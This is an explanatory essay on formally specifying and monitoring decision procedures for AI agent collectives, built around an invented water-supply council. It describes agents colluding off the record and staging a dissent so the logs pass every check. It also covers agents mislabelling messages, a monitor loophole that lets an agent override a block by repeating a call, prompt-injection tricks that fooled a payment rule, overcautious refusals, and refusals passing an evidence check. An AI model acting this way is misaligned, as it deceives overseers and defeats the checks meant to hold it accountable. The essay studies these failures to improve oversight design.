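# Can Legitimate Decision Procedures for AI Collectives Be Specified in Checkable Form?

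## AI collectives, decision procedures and what it means to check them

An AI collective is a group of AI agents that make decisions together under a shared procedure. An agent here is a program built around a language model that sends messages, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, and keeps working over many steps. The procedure is the set of written rules by which the agents combine their separate views into one decision. The rules might cover who may make proposals, how long discussion runs and how many votes a proposal needs. A computer program can easily check some of these rules, either while the agents are working or afterwards. Other rules, often the ones people care about most, are much harder to check, and it is an open question how far they can be written in a form that a program could test.

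One working example is the simulated town in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), where ten agents live for fifteen days. Any agent at the town hall may draft a proposal to add a rule, hand out shared resources or punish an agent. The agents there vote on it, and it takes effect with 70% approval. A database records every vote, message and tool call. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), each "pluralistic agent" interviews one person about a policy question and then speaks for that person in a discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate Policy Writer agent redrafts the policy after each round. A person could use such an agent to take part in far more discussions than they have time to attend.

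A large team of agents is not a collective in this sense if one lead delegates the work, because it needs no rule for joint decisions. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days to write an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

When agents decide jointly, the simplest reason they need a procedure is to choose among their different answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers consensus, a single judge, and votes in which agents rank the answers, approve a list of them or spread 25 points over them. Minor details of such rules can decide the outcome. In the paper's voting protocols, for example, the first agent's answer wins if the agents have not reached a decision by the last permitted round.

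Safety is another reason. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that agents that behave well individually can drift into collusion once they interact, and that audits of single agents miss this. They propose governing the group as a whole, with explicit norms, monitoring and sanctions. Developers have also begun to draft common formats. Parikh and Ross (2025), in *ERC-8033*, propose an interface for councils of agents that answer queries on the Ethereum blockchain. Another Ethereum draft, reported in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026), would record a group's policies, issues, ballots and results and give it a process for appeals.

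### Procedural legitimacy

A decision has procedural legitimacy when people who wanted a different outcome still have reason to accept it because of how the group reached it. Political scientists call such acceptance "losers' consent". Winners care about procedure too. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) retells the story of a woman who came to court with evidence against a traffic ticket. The judge dismissed the case without hearing her argument, and she left angry, although she had received the best result the court could give.

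People can feel inclined to accept a decision without having a reason to accept it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had 181 people vote on workplace policies, then showed all of them results that went against their vote. Participants who could explore other people's views, and listen to recordings of the experiences behind them, trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and reported understanding the decision better. But the experimenters had fixed the results in advance and picked the displayed profiles so that average support matched. This is a sensible way to study how people react to losing, but it means that trust rose in a process where the votes changed nothing. One participant, who never saw the display, suspected that the process was "rigged". The losers' consent is therefore weak evidence that anyone followed the procedure, and somebody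 has to examine the procedure itself.

### A council that cuts off the water

Take an invented case. A city has put a council of seven AI agents in charge of scheduling repairs that cut off the water supply. The council works under seven clauses:

1. The council gives notice of a proposed cut-off before discussing it.
2. At least five of the seven agents are present at the vote.
3. Each agent makes at most 40 tool calls.
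4. The council considers everyone the cut-off affects.
5. The council answers every material objection, meaning every objection that, if sound, would give a reason to decide differently.
6. The council weighs the objections.
7. The agents deliberate in good faith.

The council proposes to close a water main on Tuesday from 08:00 to 14:00. A dialysis clinic gets its water from that main. It objects that it treats patients on Tuesdays and that its machines need a steady supply. The objection is material because, if the clinic is right, the council has a reason to choose another day or find the clinic another supply.

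### Traces, predicates and monitors

Checking any of these clauses requires a trace, which is the recorded sequence of events (messages, tool calls and votes) in one run of a procedure. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents that use tools, defines a trace of tool calls as a finite sequence ⟨c₀, …, cₙ₋₁⟩. Each call cᵢ consists of the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it, the result, and the position i. The position matters most here because it puts all the calls in a single order, so "before" means "has a lower position number". Votes and messages fit the same format if the system logs each one as an event with a sender and content.

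A predicate is a yes-or-no test applied to an event or a trace. "This event is a notice" is a predicate on an event, and "a notice comes before the first discussion message" is a predicate on a trace. *Soteria* (2026) is a system that enforces rules on agents as they run. Its predicates can compare the positions of two steps, compare an argument of one call with the result of another, or follow a value from the call that produced it to the call that used it.

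A monitor is a program that reads a trace, during the run or afterwards, and reports whether the run meets a specification. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the standard construction. Someone writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about order in time, and software compiles it into a finite automaton. The automaton moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the events, and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the rule. The monitor in *Soteria* checks some rules before an action goes ahead and others when the task ends. In the water council, a monitor could block a vote that only four agents attend, but it would have to wait until the discussion ended to report an objection as unanswered, since an answer might still come.

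Clauses 1 to 3 (notice, quorum, tool calls) are syntactic requirements, which can be checked from which events occurred, in what order and how often. Clauses 4 to 7 are substantive requirements, because they depend on what the agents said, why they said it, or what effect it had. Real rules often mix the two. In *Emergence World*, the simulated town's constitution has an article on how agents earn credits, which aims to reward "meaningful participation and impact, not mere presence or popularity". It also disqualifies any pitch for credits that doesn't link to evidence, such as a blog post or a code log. A program can check whether the link is there, but counting links can't show whether the blog post was meaningful.

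An exact measure of fairness can still omit the concern that prompted it. Caiata and colleagues define equal voice for a group that chooses among options by lottery. Each of N agents should control 1/N of the probability and place it only on that agent's favourite options. The score is the share of the total probability that can be attributed to the agents in this way, which a program can compute. Suppose two agents favour option 1, a third favours option 2, and the lottery is fifty-fifty. The first two are entitled to 2/3 between them, but option 1 has only 1/2. The third gets its full 1/3, so the score is 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The woman in traffic court got the dismissal she wanted, so all the probability lay on her favourite option, and by this measure she had as much say as anyone could have. The measure captures influence over outcomes, as intended, but not whether anybody listened to her.

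### Three strengths of "checkable"

In the strongest sense of "checkable", a program can decide from one trace whether a rule was followed. For the quorum clause, the program counts the distinct agents present at the vote and compares the number with five. Anyone who runs it on the same trace gets the same answer. That answer can still be wrong, but only if the trace is wrong (for example, it lists a crashed agent as present) or someone wrote the rule incorrectly.

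A weaker sense involves replay, which means running the same decision again with one input changed to see what that input does. One could delete the clinic's objection and see whether the council still picks Tuesday. The effect can only be found by comparing runs, so no single trace contains it. Theorists call such a property a hyperproperty. Anthis and colleagues did something similar with 5,947 deliberations in which agents divided a budget, randomizing the speaking order and each agent's instructions. Every agent sent one message per round, so any single trace would have passed a check for equal turns, but comparing the runs showed that influence was unequal. Agents pulled the final budget closer to the wishes of the person they represented when they were told to write at length or to be less cooperative, or when they spoke later in the round.

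Replay mostly yields estimates, which require many runs. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that committees of language models can reach different decisions after changes that should not matter, and that making each model's execution deterministic does not by itself prevent this. If the water council switches to Wednesday in a single rerun without the objection, the switch may have nothing to do with the clinic. A fair test is to compare how often the council picks Tuesday across many runs with the objection and many without it.

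The remaining sense relies on a judge with a measurable error rate. The judge can be a person, but for AI collectives it is usually a model judge, meaning a language model that decides whether a text meets a standard stated in ordinary language. Akkil and colleagues used one to flag deceptive statements in their agents' logs, then audited the flags against the credit ledger and other records. In the town that mixed agents from several companies, 12 of the 28 flags were correct, 7 were false alarms, and 9 concerned claims that no record could settle. Some of the false alarms were truthful complaints about real thefts or arson that the judge had mistaken for fabrications. The judge was therefore right in 12 of 28 cases if the unsettled flags count as errors, or 12 of 19 if they are excluded. Because the audit covered only flagged statements, it doesn't show how many lies the judge missed. An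 error rate measured on lies about credit balances, which can be checked against a ledger, also may not apply to questions with no such record, such as "did the council weigh this objection?"

Replay seems suited to checking whether a collective weighed an objection, since weight is a kind of effect. Checking whether the collective answered the objection seems to depend more on a judge who reads the reply. Neither method is a neat fit for checking whether it considered everyone affected or deliberated in good faith.

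### Two traces that look alike

Here are two invented runs of the council's procedure on the same proposal.

| Position | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent 1 posts notice: water off Tuesday, 08:00 to 14:00 | Agent 1 posts notice: water off Tuesday, 08:00 to 14:00 |
| 1 | Agent 3 looks up the addresses on the main | Agent 3 looks up the addresses on the main |
| 2 | The clinic's objection arrives, with its treatment timetable | The clinic's objection arrives, with its treatment timetable |
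| 3 | Agent 5 looks up the repair crew's free days | Agent 5 looks up the repair crew's free days |
| 4 | Agent 5 writes that Thursday is free, but the clinic has more patients then | Agent 5 writes that the only other free day, Thursday, would be worse for the clinic |
| 5 | Agent 4 proposes a water tanker for the clinic | Agent 4 suggests sending the clinic a water tanker |
| 6 | Six agents present: five vote for, one against | Six agents present: five vote for, one against |
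| 7 | Decision: Tuesday, with a tanker | Decision: Tuesday, with a tanker |

In run A the agents were undecided, and they would have moved the repair if the clinic had been quiet on Thursdays. The evening before run B, they chose Tuesday in a shared file that the trace does not cover, and also agreed which of them would vote against it. During the run, Agent 5 looked up the free days to have something to cite.

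Run B is a case of sham compliance, in which a trace passes every check although the required consideration did not take place. A monitor finds the notice at position 0, six agents at the vote and very few tool calls. A model judge would read almost the same words in both runs. Strictly speaking, run B also breaks the clause on notice, because the agents discussed the cut-off before they announced it. The monitor misses this because it reads only the trace, where the notice comes first.

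Voting statistics don't help much either. Akkil and colleagues treat a share of 55–85% of votes in favour as healthy, and anything higher as a sign that approval is a formality. A six-member council that staged one dissent at every vote would therefore count as healthy, with 83% in favour. In their town of ten Claude agents, 98% of 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour. They place the town in the "rubber-stamp" band, but add that so much voting suggests real engagement. The voting rules may explain the high share. The proposer's vote counted automatically and a proposal passed as soon as six more agents approved it, so agents with doubts may have come too late to vote. Akkil and colleagues also warn that stable governance and "deliberation theater" can produce similar numbers.

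A discussion can also be empty without any collusion among the agents. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), whose experiments include panels of three or seven model judges, reports that a panel of weaker models can debate at length without any of them correcting their judgments. Agents may also agree too soon. When Anthis and colleagues had agents draft open-ended policy statements in 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed so readily that the Policy Writer ended every discussion at the earliest round the rules allowed.

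## Writing step order, quorum and call limits as code

The first three clauses of the water council's procedure (notice, quorum, tool calls) are syntactic, so temporal logic can express them almost word for word. The version that suits agents is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, which treats a run as a single line of events that comes to an end. To the ordinary "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) it adds operators for time, and three of them do most of the work:

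- G φ, "always φ", holds at a position if φ holds there and at every later position.
- F φ, "eventually φ", holds at a position if φ holds there or at some later position.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", holds at a position if ψ holds there or later, and φ holds at every position before ψ does.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The clauses then become:

1. (¬discuss) U notice
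2. G (vote → present ≥ 5)
3. G (calls(a) ≤ 40), for each agent a

"Discuss", "notice" and "vote" are labels, meaning predicates on single events. "Present" and "calls(a)" are counters. ContrAgent, the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, updates its counters at every event and compares them with the limit. The automaton that tracks the formula then receives only "true" or "false", so it doesn't need a separate state for every count.

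The first formula is slightly stricter than the clause. "Until" requires that notice eventually be given, so a session in which the council has nothing to propose would violate the formula. "Weak until", written W, also allows a session without notice, as long as there is no discussion either.

### Running the clauses on a trace

Here is an invented run of ten events. Five agents are online at the start.

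| Position | Event | Labels | Agents present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent 1 posts notice of the Tuesday cut-off | notice | 5 |
| 1 | Agent 3 looks up the addresses on the main | call | 5 |
| 2 | The clinic's objection arrives | objection | 5 |
| 3 | Agent 5 looks up the repair crew's free days | call | 5 |
| 4 | Agent 5 writes that only Thursday is free | discuss | 5 |
| 5 | Agent 2 loses its connection | leave | 4 |
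| 6 | Agent 1 opens a vote | vote | 4 |
| 7 | Agent 2 reconnects | join | 5 |
| 8 | Agent 4 replies to the clinic and offers a water tanker | discuss, reply | 5 |
| 9 | Agent 1 opens a vote again | vote | 5 |

Clause 1 holds because notice comes at position 0, before any discussion. Clause 3 holds because no agent makes more than one tool call. Clause 2 fails at position 6, where a vote opens with four agents present. The vote at position 9 has a quorum, but the trace still fails because "always" requires every vote to have one.

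A live monitor would have produced a different trace, because it would have rejected the attempt to open the vote at position 6. ContrAgent deletes a rejected action from the trace it monitors, and the other nine events satisfy all three formulas. An auditor would therefore need a separate log of rejected attempts to count how often the agents tried to vote without a quorum.

### What a monitor can block

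"Never hold a vote without a quorum" is a safety property, a rule that something must never happen. Once a run breaks such a rule, no later event can repair the violation. The partial run up to and including the violation is called a "bad prefix", and a monitor can enforce the rule by blocking the action that would complete it.

Rules that require something to happen eventually are called liveness properties, and no partial run can show that one has been broken. An example is the rule that every objection gets a reply, G (objection → F reply). The clinic has had no reply at position 6 but gets one at position 8, so a monitor that reported a breach at position 6 would have been wrong. ContrAgent treats the duty as pending, reminds the agent of it when the session is about to end, and records a failure only if the agent still does nothing, by which time the council has already voted.

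The remedy is to tie the duty to an event that the agents want to reach:

G (objection → (¬vote U reply))

Now the vote at position 6 is the breach, and the monitor can block it until somebody replies to the objection. If there are several objections, each needs an identifier that its reply repeats, because otherwise one reply would unblock the vote even if the other objections had none. No ordering rule can check whether a reply answers the objection. A council that never votes can also still keep the clinic waiting until the session ends.

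A deadline can also be set as a number of steps. ContrAgent can require the agent's next action to be a particular tool call and reject anything else. *AgentLTL* has a predicate for "within k steps", which a monitor can enforce once the k steps have passed.

Clause 1 is written in terms of steps, not clock time, so it would accept notice given one second before the discussion. To require a day's notice, the council would need a logic with clock times, called metric temporal logic, and a trace with timestamps. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran rules of this kind on logs they had written themselves, because none of the three collections of agent attacks they studied contained real timestamps. Under a 24-hour rule, the same data export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and failed when it was 48 hours old.

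### One set of formulas for scoring, blocking and training

*AgentLTL*, from July 2026, uses the same formulas to score finished runs, block actions during a run and train models. Its built-in predicates test whether an agent called a tool, how often, in what order, and with which arguments and results. Users can add their own yes-or-no functions. These could include a model judge, but the judge's errors would then affect the check. Users can also write rules that cover every item of a given kind in the trace, such as every file the agent read.

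The ready-made predicates are easy to misapply to a council. "Before(notice, discuss)" checks only whether the first notice came before the first discussion message, so it still passes if the council gives notice about one water main and later discusses another without notice. A rule that requires at least five "vote" calls would let one agent make a quorum by voting five times. The record of each call has no field for the agent that made it, so clause 3 works only if the system adds the caller's name to the arguments.

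The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies:

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

With equal weights, the ten-event trace scores 2/3 because it breaks one of the three clauses. The score is useful for comparing models, but it makes little sense as a degree of legitimacy, because a vote without a quorum is normally void even if the rest of the meeting followed the rules.

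The benchmark has twelve kinds of workflow, with loops, branches, and lists whose items the agent must process one by one. The tools do simple arithmetic and have meaningless names, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. A correct run takes 2 to 50 calls. Each of seven models did 360 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, the models worked unaided. Under "block-and-warn", the monitor blocked a call that broke a rule and sent the model a warning. Under "soft-block", it did the same but ended the run after three breaches of the same rule.

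| Model | Compliance, unaided | Compliance, block-and-warn | Compliance, soft-block | Correct answers, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% |
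| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% |

A correct answer is poor evidence that a model followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of steps. Qwen3-Next-80B had the opposite problem. Every model did worst on order, and most were far more reliable at choosing the right tools.

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block lowered it for three, probably because a model whose run has ended can't correct its mistakes. But block-and-warn has a large loophole. If a model immediately repeats a blocked call with the same arguments, the monitor treats the repeat as a deliberate override and allows it. The models rarely did this, so the loophole matters little for a benchmark, but it would let any agent in a council bypass the quorum requirement.

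The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on simplified workflows. Half of its reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from correct answers and a quarter from closeness to a reference run. On workflow patterns it had not seen in training, its correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its mean compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. It improved by a similar amount when the tools had unfamiliar names. On the full benchmark, its correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its calls per run fell from about 50 to 9. The model seems to have learned something general about following steps in order, though the mixed reward makes it hard to tell how much the compliance score contributed. It still solved none of the tasks that put branches inside nested loops.

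Another of the paper's experiments shows how a run can satisfy a sensible formula for the wrong reason. The models had to find functions in code repositories, under the rule that every file path, identifier or number in the answer must appear in the output of some tool. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes automatically. When the researchers told the models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, more answers passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals. The council's rule that every objection gets a reply has the same weakness. A trace with no objections satisfies it, so the council could comply by keeping the clinic's message out of the log.

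### Enforcers and their guarantees

A council could also tell its agents the rules in their prompts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* compares this with enforcement on customer-service tasks in seven fields. The written procedure forbids some of these tasks. Without the procedure, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks but handled only 32% of the forbidden ones correctly. With the procedure in its prompt, it handled 94% of the forbidden tasks correctly but became too cautious and completed only 64% of the permitted ones. With ContrAgent blocking its calls, it handled 98% of the forbidden tasks correctly and completed 90% of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, the score on forbidden tasks fell to 45% using the prompt but stayed at 98% using ContrAgent.

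*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules while the model is still writing a tool call. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C has the model generate an alternative. Open models can regenerate a single argument. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so they must regenerate the whole call.

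In tests on retail and airline customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C, and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. The design guarantees this, so the increase in tasks completed within the rules is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

Agent-C's rules can also query a system's current state, for instance to confirm that an order belongs to the logged-in customer. A quorum rule could use such a query to check which agents are connected at the time of the vote, without relying on "join" and "leave" messages.

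Formulas about positions assume that the events form a single line, but seven agents working at once may have no meaningful common order. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, deal with this by tracking causes. Their system, first called PCAS and now FORGE, builds a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it: messages the agent received, results of its tool calls, and its own previous steps. Users write rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. Before an action goes ahead, the monitor follows the links backwards and applies the rules to what it finds. In this style, the notice clause might read:

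Deny(m) :- Discuss(m, p), not Informed(m, p).

Under this rule, the monitor blocks message m about proposal p unless notice of p is somewhere in m's history. This captures the purpose of notice better than clause 1 does. In a plain log, the notice at position 0 comes before Agent 5's message at position 4 even if the notice never reached Agent 5. In the graph, no path leads from the notice to the message in that case, so the monitor blocks the message.

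The links show only possible influence, though, because FORGE links a message to everything in the model's context when it wrote the message. Links to material that had no influence only cause unnecessary blocking when a rule forbids an influence, such as "send nothing that draws on secret files", but they can wrongly let an action through when a rule requires one, such as notice or approval. A link from a notice also doesn't show that the agent took the notice into account.

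Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that research drug safety. When the access rules were only in a prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests for data from the US Food and Drug Administration in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still got the right answer in all 15 trials, but took about 20% longer.

FORGE reduced task completion more on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text that agents read. Adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's prompt cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

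FORGE guarantees that forbidden actions never take place, provided that every relevant action passes through its monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts. Its rules can require that something has already happened, but not that something will happen later, so it couldn't express "every objection eventually gets a reply". It could express "every objection gets a reply before the vote", because the monitor can check the record of earlier events at the time of the vote.

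### Rules for meetings and institutions

*Formalizing Robert's Rules of Order* (Prakken, 1997) expressed rules from the best-known American manual of parliamentary procedure in logic. It modelled a meeting as a state that changes when somebody performs a procedural act, such as making a motion. The planned software would determine whether an act breaks the rules, how it changes the state, and how a participant can obtain a particular procedural result. Under one sample rule, if the chair has stated a debatable motion, it becomes open to debate in the next state.

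Some facts, such as which motion is pending, stay true until an event changes them, and restating them in logic at every moment is awkward. Prakken instead kept them in a meeting record that the software updates and checks, much as monitors now use counters.

The sample rule gives the consequence of the chair stating the motion, but doesn't determine when the chair should state it. Prakken also listed as open questions how software should let people violate the procedure and how they could set it aside when necessary.

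Dahlstrom and Shanks (2006), in *Software support for face-to-face parliamentary procedure*, explicitly leave much more to the chair. Their program shows a meeting which motions are pending and which are currently allowed, but it is only advisory and the chair presides, because Robert's Rules "rely on subjective determinations". For example, the chair should refuse a motion intended to obstruct the meeting, but the motion's text may not reveal that intent.

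Their program also has an "ignore rules" checkbox, because real meetings depart from the rules and the software has to follow what happens. When a student council tried the program, the display was projected behind the chair, who couldn't see when it was wrong.

An AI council with a strict monitor has no such checkbox unless its designers provide one. Suppose a water main bursts and the council can't wait for notice. The exception can go into the formula:

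(¬discuss) W (notice ∨ suspended)

This allows discussion to start after either a notice or a decision to suspend the rule (∨ means "or"). The suspension needs its own rule, perhaps that five agents must vote for it. A program can check that five agents voted for it, but not that there was an emergency.

A procedure also needs consequences for breaches that nobody blocked. In an experimental companion to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) set these out in a "governance manifest", a public, machine-readable file of the institution's rules. It lists the states an agent can be in (active, warned, fined, suspended), the permitted moves between them, the size of the fines and how an agent can regain good standing. A cryptographic fingerprint shows which version was in force.

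Each rule has six parts. For the council's notice clause they might be:

- who: any agent on the council
- duty: must not
- action: discuss
- object: a proposed cut-off
- condition: no notice is on the trace
- or else: the agent moves from "active" to "warned"

One program, the Oracle, turns public data into cases. Another, the Controller, carries out only the moves the manifest permits and logs each one.

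Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried this on pairs of AI-run firms that repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Such firms tend to collude by taking one market each. The institution relied on deterrence and did not block any of their choices. Deterrence should work if p × S ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of detection, S the expected penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 ungoverned runs and 5.6% of the 90 runs under the manifest. A written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference.

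The rule required firms to choose their quantities independently, but the Oracle had only market data, and the study also measured collusion by how far the firms had divided the markets. The result is good evidence that the firms stopped dividing the markets, but weaker evidence that they decided independently.

### Exact formulas, fallible labels

The Oracle's difficulty is general. A formula can be exact about labels, but something has to attach those labels to events. Kekatos and colleagues measured how much this matters by replaying recorded agent runs. They wrote five rules requiring approval before risky kinds of action, such as deleting data, making payments or sending information out. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection in which each step looks harmless by itself. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo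 runs, which is far too many for automatic blocking.

AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals because its users send one message at the start and never get another turn. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flagged every payment, and a simple list of risky tools would have flagged the same payments. Users can approve actions in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and in 52.5% of its runs they gave permission before the agent changed anything.

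Rules that used more of the history did better, but attackers could forge parts of that history. One rule flagged bank transfers only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. This reduced false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers then planted a line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker's account, and the rule accepted 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. They changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came from a lookup the agent had made. This stopped all the planted lines they tried and caused no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the directory could still evade the rule.

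Labelling also went wrong without any attacker. The software assigned labels by keyword, and the approval keyword "ack" matched unrelated Slack tools. After the researchers corrected this, the labels fully agreed with a person's for 47 of 54 tools. The share of harmless AgentDojo runs that were flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9% across four labelling schemes.

The logic, by contrast, caused no problems. Three separately built monitoring programs, one with a formally verified core, flagged the same 347 attacks in STAC. They would also agree about the water council. But if the council's agents label their own messages, an agent can open the discussion early by marking its message "question", and all three programs will still report that clause 1 holds.

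## What is lost in translating written rules into formal ones

The first three clauses of the water council's procedure fit temporal logic well, partly because they are simple. Written procedures often also grant permissions, make exceptions, and specify what should happen after somebody breaks a rule. Whether temporal logic can represent these is disputed. Somebody also has to decide what the words cover, and once a program enforces the result, there may be nobody who can waive it. Translation can change a rule in all these ways before any agent tries to exploit it.

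### Duties that arise when somebody breaks a rule

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that temporal logic may be unsuitable for legal norms. His example is an invented privacy law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

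A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time. It then realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so section 3 still prohibited collecting the medical information, and the company broke the law. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed that it had.

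A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information. The natural translation of "A is forbidden" is G ¬A, which means "A never happens". A breach would then mean that A never happens and also happens, which is a contradiction, so a duty that depends on the breach could never arise. To get around this, Governatori added an operator, ⊗, for duties that make up for a breach. The formula ¬A ⊗ B holds if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens then or later.

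Permissions also need a translation. Logicians usually define "permitted" as "not forbidden". If "forbidden" means "never happens", then "not forbidden" means "happens at some point", so "A is permitted" becomes F A. This gives four formulas, and the company's run satisfies all of them:

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the run satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, A is forbidden, but B makes up for it | The company collects the personal information, then destroys it |
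| C → F A | With a court order, A is permitted | There is never a court order |
| G ¬A → G ¬D | If A is forbidden, so is D | The company does A, so "A never happens" is false; afterwards it does neither A nor D |
| F A → F D | If A is permitted, so is D | The company does both |

A monitor using these formulas would report that the company complied, although every lawyer Governatori asked thought it had not.

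Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in this translation, not in the logic. The second formula treats being permitted to do something as eventually doing it, so taken literally it requires anyone with a court order to collect personal information. The third forbids collecting medical information only if the company never collects personal information, so a company can escape section 3 by breaking section 1.

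Their alternative has no symbol for permission. It sorts runs into classes directly. A run is fully compliant if, at every step, there is either a court order or no collection of either kind:

G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))

It is weakly compliant if the company illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys it every time, and never illegally collects medical information:

F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D)

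All other runs are violations:

F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

The company's run is a violation because it collects medical information without a court order, which is the answer the lawyers gave.

Governatori had already conceded that his paradox defeats only one translation. But he thought it useless to work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match, because people would have to do all the legal reasoning first. This seems too strong as an objection to monitoring, because people can do the reasoning once and a monitor can then apply the result to thousands of runs that nobody has seen. He is right, though, that people have to do it. Section 3 refers to permission, while the formula ¬C → ¬D refers only to a court order, so somebody had to work out that the two were equivalent. If a new section allowed companies to collect personal information with the person's consent, somebody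 would have to find and rewrite every formula that relied on that equivalence. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, reviewed 46 studies and found that most did not consider changes in the law.

One way to reduce the rewriting is to keep the rules separate and let them refer to each other. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, did this for American blood bank regulations. One regulation requires a hepatitis B test on every donation, and another exempts donations of source plasma. Merging these two into one formula is easy, but the full testing rule has six exceptions, some with qualifications of their own, and merged formulas can grow exponentially. Dinesh and colleagues instead extended temporal logic so that it labels each rule as an obligation or a permission and lets one rule depend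 on what another implies. In their system, nobody can violate a permission, which matters only as an exception to an obligation.

### Late notice and late objections

Suppose the water council must give a day's notice before it discusses a cut-off, and normally stops taking objections when the discussion opens. It then adds a rule: if notice was late, hear late objections. This is a duty that arises on a breach, and ordinary temporal logic can express it:

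G (late → G (objection → (¬vote U heard)))

The monitor labels the opening of a discussion "late" if notice came less than a day earlier. After a late opening, each new objection blocks the vote until the agents have received it. As before, each objection needs its own identifier. No paradox arises, because the formula treats the breach as an event in the trace and doesn't need to state both that late notice is forbidden and that it happened.

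The council may come to treat late notice as an option. If this formula replaced the one that requires a day's notice, a council that gave an hour's notice every week and then heard every late objection would pass every time, even though the clinic had lost most of the day it should have had to prepare its case. The council should therefore keep both formulas and report late notice that it has remedied as a separate category, like the "weakly compliant" runs of Alechina and colleagues.

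A formula for a deadline can also fail to distinguish acting late from never acting. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) gives the example of an Australian code that requires telephone companies to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. A company that misses the deadline has broken the code but must still acknowledge the complaint. Governatori calls such duties "perdurant". The formula "acknowledge within two days" becomes false if the deadline passes without an acknowledgement, and it stays false even if the company sends one later. If a council's monitor had only a formula of this kind, it would return the same verdict for notice given an hour late as for notice never given. A second formula, requiring notice before the vote, would separate the two cases.

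When there are many such duties, tracking each one individually may be easier. In *Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan), a norm comes into force when its condition becomes true, stays in force until a deadline, and brings a sanction if an agent violates it. A council's monitor could list these duties and record whether each is pending, met, broken or remedied.

### What counts as a cut-off?

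All these formulas rely on labels, and somebody has to decide what each label covers. Clause 1 requires notice of a "cut-off". Closing the main is clearly a cut-off, but it is less clear whether the label covers a repair that keeps the main open at half pressure. Most homes would barely notice, while the clinic's dialysis machines might stop.

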